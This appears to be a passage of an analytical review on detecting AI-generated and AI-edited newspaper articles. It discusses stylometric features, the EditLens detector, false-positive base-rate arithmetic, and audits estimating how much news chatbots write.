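Nearly all the tests described so far compare articles that a journalist wrote alone with articles that a model wrote alone. In a newsroom, though, a reporter may write the story and then ask a chatbot to shorten it, fix the grammar or improve the opening. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Jenna Russell and colleagues) cites a 2025 survey in which more than half of journalists used AI to edit their work and only about a third used it to generate text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, in which about two-thirds of the writing requests were for changes to the user's own text. A detector for newspapers therefore has to handle edited copy. False alarms also matter far more than in a balanced test, because people write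 most newspaper articles.

### What editing does to the counts

Zhengyang Shan, Yukyung Lee and Sophie Hao compared generated and edited text in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*. They collected about 5,000 human texts from Wikipedia, the how-to site WikiHow, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories, and had eight open models write about 40,000 texts of the same kinds. None of the texts were news, so the results apply to newspapers only by analogy.

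They reduced each text to 14 numbers, including the type-token ratio, average sentence length, the share of punctuation, two readability scores and entropy, which is the Shannon index applied to the words of a single text. None of the numbers is a part-of-speech share. El Attar and colleagues based lexical density on tags, but here it is the share of tokens that consist of letters and are not on NLTK's stopword list. In the library sentence, 14 of the 22 tokens qualify, so the lexical density is 63.6%.

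A logistic regression on these numbers separated human from generated text with 91.7% accuracy overall. When the eight models were tested one at a time, accuracy was between 92% and 99% for seven of them and 79.5% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, although the smaller GPT-OSS 20B was among the easiest to detect. Two commercial models were also hard to detect, with accuracy of 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4 mini. Generated text had higher entropy and a higher type-token ratio than human text, the reverse of the results for the 2023 base models on news. Length does not explain this result. When Shan, Lee and Hao sorted the texts into four groups of similar length and trained a classifier on each, accuracy stayed between 90% and 95%, and the type-token ratio was the most useful feature in every group.

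They then had three of the models revise 200 human texts from each source. The 31 instructions ranged from fixing spelling to paraphrasing, adding detail and cutting words, and each came with three target amounts of change. Setting aside 20 source texts for training left 273,420 edited texts. They measured how much each text had changed by counting the word insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn the original into the edited version, then dividing by the length of the longer one. Of the edited texts, 88% differed from their originals by at least 40%, and only 2% differed by less than 20%. The experiment is therefore mostly about heavy rewriting, not the light corrections a copy editor makes.

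The table compares the 14 counts with two versions of EditLens, a neural detector that Thai and colleagues built for edited text. The first three numeric columns give the AUROC for each pair of text types.

| Detector | Human or generated | Edited or generated | Human or edited | Edited texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 counts | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.80 | 17.5% |
| EditLens, RoBERTa version | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 60.6% |
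| EditLens, Llama version | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 76.0% |
| 14 counts and EditLens (Llama) averaged | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 56.0% |

The counts are very good at telling edited text from generated text but poor at telling edited text from human text. Averaging the counts with EditLens gave the best separation of edited from generated text, but detected editing less well than EditLens alone. The counts' weakness may be partly because their edited training examples were all versions of the same 20 source texts, while EditLens was trained on tens of thousands of examples.

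A detector trained only on fully human and fully generated text does even worse on edited copy. The logistic regression flagged 8.5% of the edited texts that had changed by up to a fifth and 32.4% of those that had changed by 60% to 80%. It was about 94% accurate on fully human and fully generated text, so it probably flags around 6% of untouched human texts at the same cut-off and can barely distinguish them from lightly edited ones.

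### Why edited text does not look generated

If editing made human text a little more like generated text, both entropy and the type-token ratio should rise. Overall, the ratio rose slightly but entropy fell. The breakdown by kind of edit below suggests a simple reason. Each figure is the average change in a feature divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Kind of edit | Number of words | Type-token ratio | Entropy |
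|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting words | −0.70 | +0.80 | −0.61 |
| Making the text clearer | −0.47 | +0.66 | −0.17 |
| Improving the flow | −0.41 | +0.64 | −0.08 |
| Adding detail | +0.19 | +0.07 | +0.47 |
| Fixing grammar | +0.03 | −0.30 | +0.03 |

Most of the edits shortened the text. Shortening a text by itself raises the type-token ratio, and it lowers entropy because a shorter text has room for fewer different words. The edits that cut the most words changed both features the most, and the one kind that lengthened the text raised entropy. Much of the apparent effect of editing style on these two features may therefore come from the change in length.

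Shan, Lee and Hao conclude that the clearest mark of editing is a fall in lexical density, the share of words that are content words. They report a change of −3.10 on the same scale as the table, which would mean that only about one edited text in a thousand gained lexical density if the changes followed a bell curve. Their own breakdowns conflict with this. Lexical density rose by between 0.17 and 0.45 in seven of the eight kinds of edit, and barely changed when the model only fixed grammar. It also rose in four of the five sources and fell only for Wikipedia. An overall fall that large cannot be the average of those figures, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. The breakdowns fit better with the finding mentioned earlier that human research writing contains more stopwords than versions paraphrased by a model.

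The 14 features also leave out the most obvious evidence, the frequency of particular words. "Notably" was 27 times as common in the edited texts as in human writing, "consequently" 21 times and "additionally" six times. A detector that counted individual words could use this, as could a neural one, so the poor score of 0.80 applies to these 14 features and not to counting in general. But a reporter can easily delete "notably", and a news editor might do so anyway.

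### Scoring the amount of editing

Most revision leaves no clear boundary between human and machine text, unlike a story in which a reporter writes four paragraphs and a chatbot adds a fifth. If a model rephrases every sentence of a reporter's paragraph, the ideas and their order are the reporter's but the wording is mixed, so it makes no sense to label each word as human or machine. Thai and colleagues therefore built EditLens to estimate how much a model changed a text, on a scale from 0 to 1.

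To train it, they needed a number for the amount of change in each example. They took human texts from before 2022, including BBC, CNN and Daily Mail news, and had three chatbot models edit them, using prompts from a list of 303. For each pair they computed

change = 1 − cos(original, edited)

where the cosine compares the embeddings of the two texts. Suppose a grammar fix leaves a similarity of 0.98 and a full rewrite leaves 0.70. The two edited texts then get targets of 0.02 and 0.30. Thai and colleagues treated any change below 0.03 as too small to matter, so the first text would still count as human. EditLens sees both versions only in the sense that the target depends on both. The network itself receives just the edited text, as it would in use, and learns to predict the number.

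Three people with long experience of AI writing compared pairs of edited texts and judged which one the model had changed more. Their agreement with the cosine measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, so the measure is a reasonable but rough target.

EditLens reached a macro F1 of 0.90 when sorting texts into human, edited and generated. Two commercial detectors, GPTZero and the 2025 version of Pangram, reached 0.73 and 0.70. About two-thirds of the difference came from edited text, where EditLens had an F1 of 0.87, GPTZero 0.51 and Pangram 0.43. Pangram nearly always gave scores close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room for an edited class between them. Both commercial detectors also trailed on human text, with F1 scores of about 0.77 against 0.90, and slightly on generated text. EditLens lost five points on text by a model missing from its training and four on company emails,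 which it had not seen either. Three of its four developers work for Pangram, but Shan, Lee and Hao independently found that it detects editing well.

The score is less useful for deciding what a reporter did. When Shan, Lee and Hao ran the Llama version on their edited texts, it classified 27% of them as generated. The share was 40% for texts edited by Llama 3.3 and 12% for those edited by GPT-OSS. The Llama version also labelled 57% of the texts as edited when the instruction was only to fix spelling, grammar or punctuation. A newspaper that permits such corrections would have to ignore most of those flags.

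Newer methods try to describe the editing in more detail. *MixDetect* (2026) presents a detector that scores each word to separate how much of a text a model edited from how heavily it edited those parts. Its overall scores rank texts much as EditLens does, with rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.94. In an invented example, a model might rewrite a fifth of an article almost completely (0.2 × 0.9) or lightly edit nine-tenths of it (0.9 × 0.2). Both give an overall score of 0.18, but an editor would probably treat the two cases differently. *Beyond the Final Actor* (2026) introduces a four-class detector that separates who created a text from who edited it, using the structure of the argument to identify the creator and the style of short passages to identify the editor.

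### What one flag is worth

Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 articles, 25 of them written by a model, and its detector correctly labels 91.57% of both the human and the machine articles. That is the accuracy of Iaquinta and von Atzingen's best network. The detector catches about 23 of the 25 machine articles, but it also wrongly flags about 82 of the 975 human ones. Only about 22% of the 105 flagged articles are machine-written.

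The general formula, for a share π of machine-written articles, a detector that catches a fraction t of them and a false positive rate f, is

share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The human articles outnumber the machine ones by 39 to 1, so the result depends mostly on f. The table compares different detectors on the same 1,000 articles. The last two rows cover the case where the 25 machine articles are human stories that a model rewrote, and use the catch rates that Shan, Lee and Hao measured on texts that were not news.

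| Detector | Caught, of 25 | Human articles flagged, of 975 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91.57% right on both classes | 23 | 82 | 22% |
| Same catch rate, 1% false positives | 23 | 10 | 70% |
| Same catch rate, 0.1% false positives | 23 | 1 | 96% |
| 14 counts on edited text, 1% false positives | 4 | 10 | 31% |
| EditLens on edited text, 1% false positives | 19 | 10 | 66% |

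The second and third rows are generous to the detector, because raising its cut-off to reduce false alarms usually means it also catches fewer machine-written articles. Even so, at a 1% false positive rate, three in ten of the flagged reporters would be innocent.

How often a detector's flags are right also depends on the share of a newspaper's articles that models write. With a 1% false positive rate and the same catch rate at both papers, 39% of flags would be right at a paper where models write 0.7% of the articles, and 94% at a paper where they write 15%. An editor needs to know this share to work out how likely a flag is to be right, but the share is usually what the editor is trying to find out.

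If errors are independent, a reporter who writes 100 stories a year has a 63% chance of at least one false flag at a 1% false positive rate, and a 10% chance at 0.1%. But the errors probably aren't independent, because a reporter whose ordinary style resembles a chatbot's will set off the detector repeatedly. Five flags on one person are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if the errors were independent.

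Running the detector on what the same reporter published before ChatGPT avoids part of this problem. Russell and colleagues did this for ten reporters, chosen because Pangram had flagged several of their recent articles. Pangram flagged almost nothing they wrote before November 2022, then 15.7% of their articles from 2023, 36.1% from 2024 and 40.4% from 2025. Their natural style can't explain that rise. But a change of subject or house style could produce a smaller rise, and the comparison is impossible for a reporter who started after 2022.

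Even when a detector correctly flags AI text in an article, the reporter may not have generated it. Of the articles that Pangram labelled human and that had quotations long enough to test, 3.4% contained a quotation that it labelled as AI text. The reporter probably received one of these quotations, about school playgrounds, already written. A reporter who copies a press release accurately can include machine-written sentences without using a chatbot. Russell and colleagues decline to draw conclusions about any individual from their results, and Thai and colleagues warn that false accusations can do serious harm. A flag from any detector based on counts justifies, at most, asking the reporter for notes and drafts.

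### Estimating how much of the news models write

Someone who wants a total for a whole newspaper does not need every flag to be right, only to know how often the detector errs. If it flags a share q of all the articles, then the true share is

π = (q − f) / (t − f)

In the example above, the detector flags 10.5% of the articles, four times the true share. Correcting for the error rates gives (10.5 − 8.43) / (91.57 − 8.43), or 2.5%, which is the true share. But the correction depends on accurate error rates. If the false positive rate at this newspaper were a point higher than the editor assumed, the estimate would be 3.7%, and if it were a point lower, 1.3%. Such mistakes hardly matter with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

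For the Turkish study *From Perceptions To Evidence*, Ozancan Ozdemir took 1,800 articles that three newspapers had published in 2021, before any chatbot could have helped write them, and had ChatGPT revise each one in the newspaper's style without changing its length, facts or quotations. This is much closer to newsroom use than asking a model to write from a headline. He removed stopwords and unnecessary punctuation, which would be useful to a count-based detector, and fine-tuned a Turkish BERT model. It labelled 97.92% of 360 test articles correctly. It flagged about 2.5% of more than 3,500 items from 2023 to 2026, which he took as the share that a language model had rewritten or revised. That share is close to the model's error rate of about 2.1% on the test articles.

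If errors were split evenly between the two classes, the false positive rate would be 2.08% and the corrected share only 0.4%. Ozdemir's reported precision and recall imply a lower false positive rate of about 0.6%, which would give a corrected share of 1.9%, but they don't fit his reported F1, so it isn't clear which figures to trust. The results over time also look like what a constant error rate would produce. Each newspaper's share stayed between 1.3% and 3.6% from 2023 to 2026 with no upward trend, although chatbots became far more common in those years. The later items have no true labels, but running the detector on articles from early 2022 would have shown how many it flags when the true share is zero.

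In *Echoes of Automation*, Ansari, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied more than 40,000 articles from 2020 to 2024. Some were opinion pieces from national, local and college newspapers, and the rest came from a separate collection of articles from local newspapers, radio and television. To limit false alarms, they counted an article as machine-written only if at least two of three detectors (Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and GPTZero) flagged it. As a baseline, they ran the detectors on about 17,000 Washington Post articles from 2012 to 2017. Binoculars wrongly flagged 0.04% of these, Fast-DetectGPT 2.97% and GPTZero 0.12%.

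After ChatGPT's release, the share of opinion pieces that detectors flagged rose about tenfold in local newspapers, by a factor of 8.6 in college newspapers and by less in national ones. The rise is probably real, but the size of the multiple means little. Almost every piece flagged before the end of 2022 must have been a false positive, so the multiple compares later AI use with the detectors' earlier errors. The local collection has 2,475 opinion pieces from 2020 to 2022 and 1,352 from the next two years. If the detectors had flagged five of the earlier pieces and 27 of the later ones, the rate would have risen from 0.2% to 2.0%, a tenfold increase. Five more false positives in the early period would have halved the multiple without any change in how reporters work. The formula instead subtracts the early rate from the later one, which makes it far less sensitive to such accidents.

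Some of the flagged items in the broadcast and radio collections were templated weather forecasts and subscription advertisements. Two of the three detectors measure how predictable the words are, and templated text is very predictable whether or not a language model was involved. The researchers also counted only articles they judged to be fully machine-written, so the results leave out most edited copy.

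### The audit of American newspapers

The best evidence for real newspapers comes from Russell and colleagues, some of whom work for Pangram. They ran its detector on 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 9.1% of the articles as AI-generated or mixed, and slightly more than half of those as AI-generated. A mixed label means that some segments looked human-written and others machine-written. It does not show whether a model drafted or polished the machine-like segments.

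| Articles | Share labelled generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| All newspapers | 9.1% |
| Newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller newspapers | 9.3% |
| Articles in English | 8.0% |
| Articles in other languages, mostly Spanish | 31.0% |
| New York Times, Washington Post and Wall Street Journal, news | 0.7% |
| The same three newspapers, opinion | 4.6% |

Half of the small newspapers had a share below about 3%, but a minority that use AI heavily raised the average. One site, the Argonaut, published only generated articles under the names of invented reporters. At the three national newspapers, most of the flagged opinion pieces came from guests such as politicians and executives, and almost none came from regular columnists.

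False positives can't explain a total of 9.1%. Pangram flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, or 0.10%. Those pieces came from national newspapers and might not represent the routine copy of a small local paper, which is more likely to use templates. Weather reports are the most obvious candidates for false positives because they have the highest average AI score of any topic, but they make up less than 1% of the articles and could account for only about 0.2 percentage points of the total.

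Judgments about particular articles are much less reliable than the total. Russell and colleagues ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labelled generated and 500 that it had labelled human. GPTZero's label differed from Pangram's for 108 articles in the first group and 10 in the second. At the proportions found in the audit, excluding mixed articles, GPTZero would flag about 5.9% of articles as generated, compared with 5.2% for Pangram, but about three in ten of GPTZero's flags would fall on articles that Pangram labels human.

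Newspapers rarely tell readers when they use AI. The researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed it. Twelve of the newspapers had a public policy that allowed AI, two had one that banned it, and 186 had none. A missing disclosure is not always a failure. A few of the flagged articles may be false alarms, and some reporters may have used a model only to correct their grammar, which many readers would accept without a note.

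Russell and colleagues also checked 100 articles labelled generated and 100 labelled human for factual errors, and found at least one invented or incorrect claim in 41 of the first group and five of the second. Typical errors were made-up quotations, wrong statistics and wrong dates. This gap is much larger than the one in the American election news of 2023, where detectors flagged real and fake articles at nearly the same rate, but the two studies measure different things, because an honest article with one wrong date is not fake news. Even so, a detector is not a good test of accuracy. At these rates, Pangram would label about two-thirds of the articles that contain such an error as human, because it labels far more articles human than generated.

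### The style of flagged articles

Ansari and colleagues also compared the style of machine-written and human-written opinion pieces. They used about 600 paragraphs of at least eight sentences, choosing those that GPTZero had labelled human or AI with the most confidence. This makes the comparison circular, because the results describe how text that GPTZero labels AI differs from text it labels human, and any bias in the detector appears as a difference in style.

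They report that the AI paragraphs had more modifiers, function words, and nouns and punctuation. One of the values is 119, so they can't be percentages and look like counts. In Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues' data, prepositions, determiners and auxiliaries make up about 24% of journalists' tokens, so 74 such words would imply a paragraph of about 300 tokens, which is plausible for eight or more sentences. The table shows each group's calculated share of the three groups' total.

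| Group | Human paragraphs | AI paragraphs | Increase | Share, human | Share, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives, adverbs and numbers | 38.50 | 47.68 | 24% | 18.4% | 18.5% |
| Prepositions, determiners and auxiliaries | 74.30 | 91.15 | 23% | 35.5% | 35.3% |
| Nouns and punctuation | 96.57 | 119.30 | 24% | 46.1% | 46.2% |

All three groups grew by almost exactly the same proportion, so the mix hardly changed. If these are plain counts, the AI paragraphs were simply about 23% longer. The figures don't show that models use more modifiers or function words than journalists do.

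Names are an exception. The number of people, nationalities and groups fell from 6.56 to 5.33 per paragraph even though the paragraphs grew, a drop of about a third relative to length. This agrees with Gude and colleagues' finding that journalists use more proper names than models. Russell and colleagues noticed the same thing in their ten reporters, whose earlier articles named specific people and places where the flagged articles used phrases such as "a comprehensive initiative".

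The vocabulary result has a different problem. Ansari and colleagues measured vocabulary with Brunet's index, following Tripto, Venkatraman and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Creative Choke Points for AI Generated Texts*. The index rose from 65.65 in human paragraphs to 75.87 in AI ones, and they took this to mean that AI makes the vocabulary richer. The usual formula, for N words of which V are distinct, is

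W = N^(V^(−0.165))

A higher score means a poorer vocabulary. A 300-word paragraph scores 11.3 if it has 180 distinct words and 13.3 if it has only 120. If the index runs in the usual direction, the AI paragraphs had less varied words, as most other studies of chatbots have found. But the reported values are far outside the normal range. A 300-word paragraph would score 65.65 only if it used six or seven different words. The values must come from another version of the formula, and without knowing which one, nobody can tell whether the vocabulary became richer or poorer.

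Ansari and colleagues also found that GPTZero's scores were highest in the first 40% of the sentences in flagged articles and lowest in the last 20%. They suggest that the articles' writers let a chatbot start the piece and wrote the conclusion themselves. But Tripto and colleagues found that the differences between human and machine text vary between introduction, body and conclusion even when one author wrote everything. Without GPTZero's scores for articles that a model wrote from start to finish, it is unclear whether the decline reflects human-written conclusions or how GPTZero treats endings.

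Style counts are more informative about large collections than about single articles. For Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the Llama version of EditLens on 490,000 English webpages from 2021 to 2026. EditLens flagged about 1% of the pages from before ChatGPT, which they attribute mainly to false positives, and 10% of those from July 2026. It flagged 35% of the pages with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. On 62,370 pages, EditLens and Pangram's commercial detector gave similar totals but disagreed on 4% of the pages.

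Bestvater and colleagues also counted a few features directly. On pages dated after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and Oxford commas rose from 34 to 56. At those rates, a 600-word article would average 0.35 em dashes in 2023 and 0.67 in 2026, and about half of the articles would have none even in 2026. The difference is useless for judging a single story, but 10,000 such articles would contain roughly 3,500 dashes in 2023 and 6,700 in 2026, a gap far too large to be chance. Estimating the share of machine-written articles from this gap would require knowing how often people and current chatbots each use the dash, and people's habits may also be changing as they read more chatbot text.
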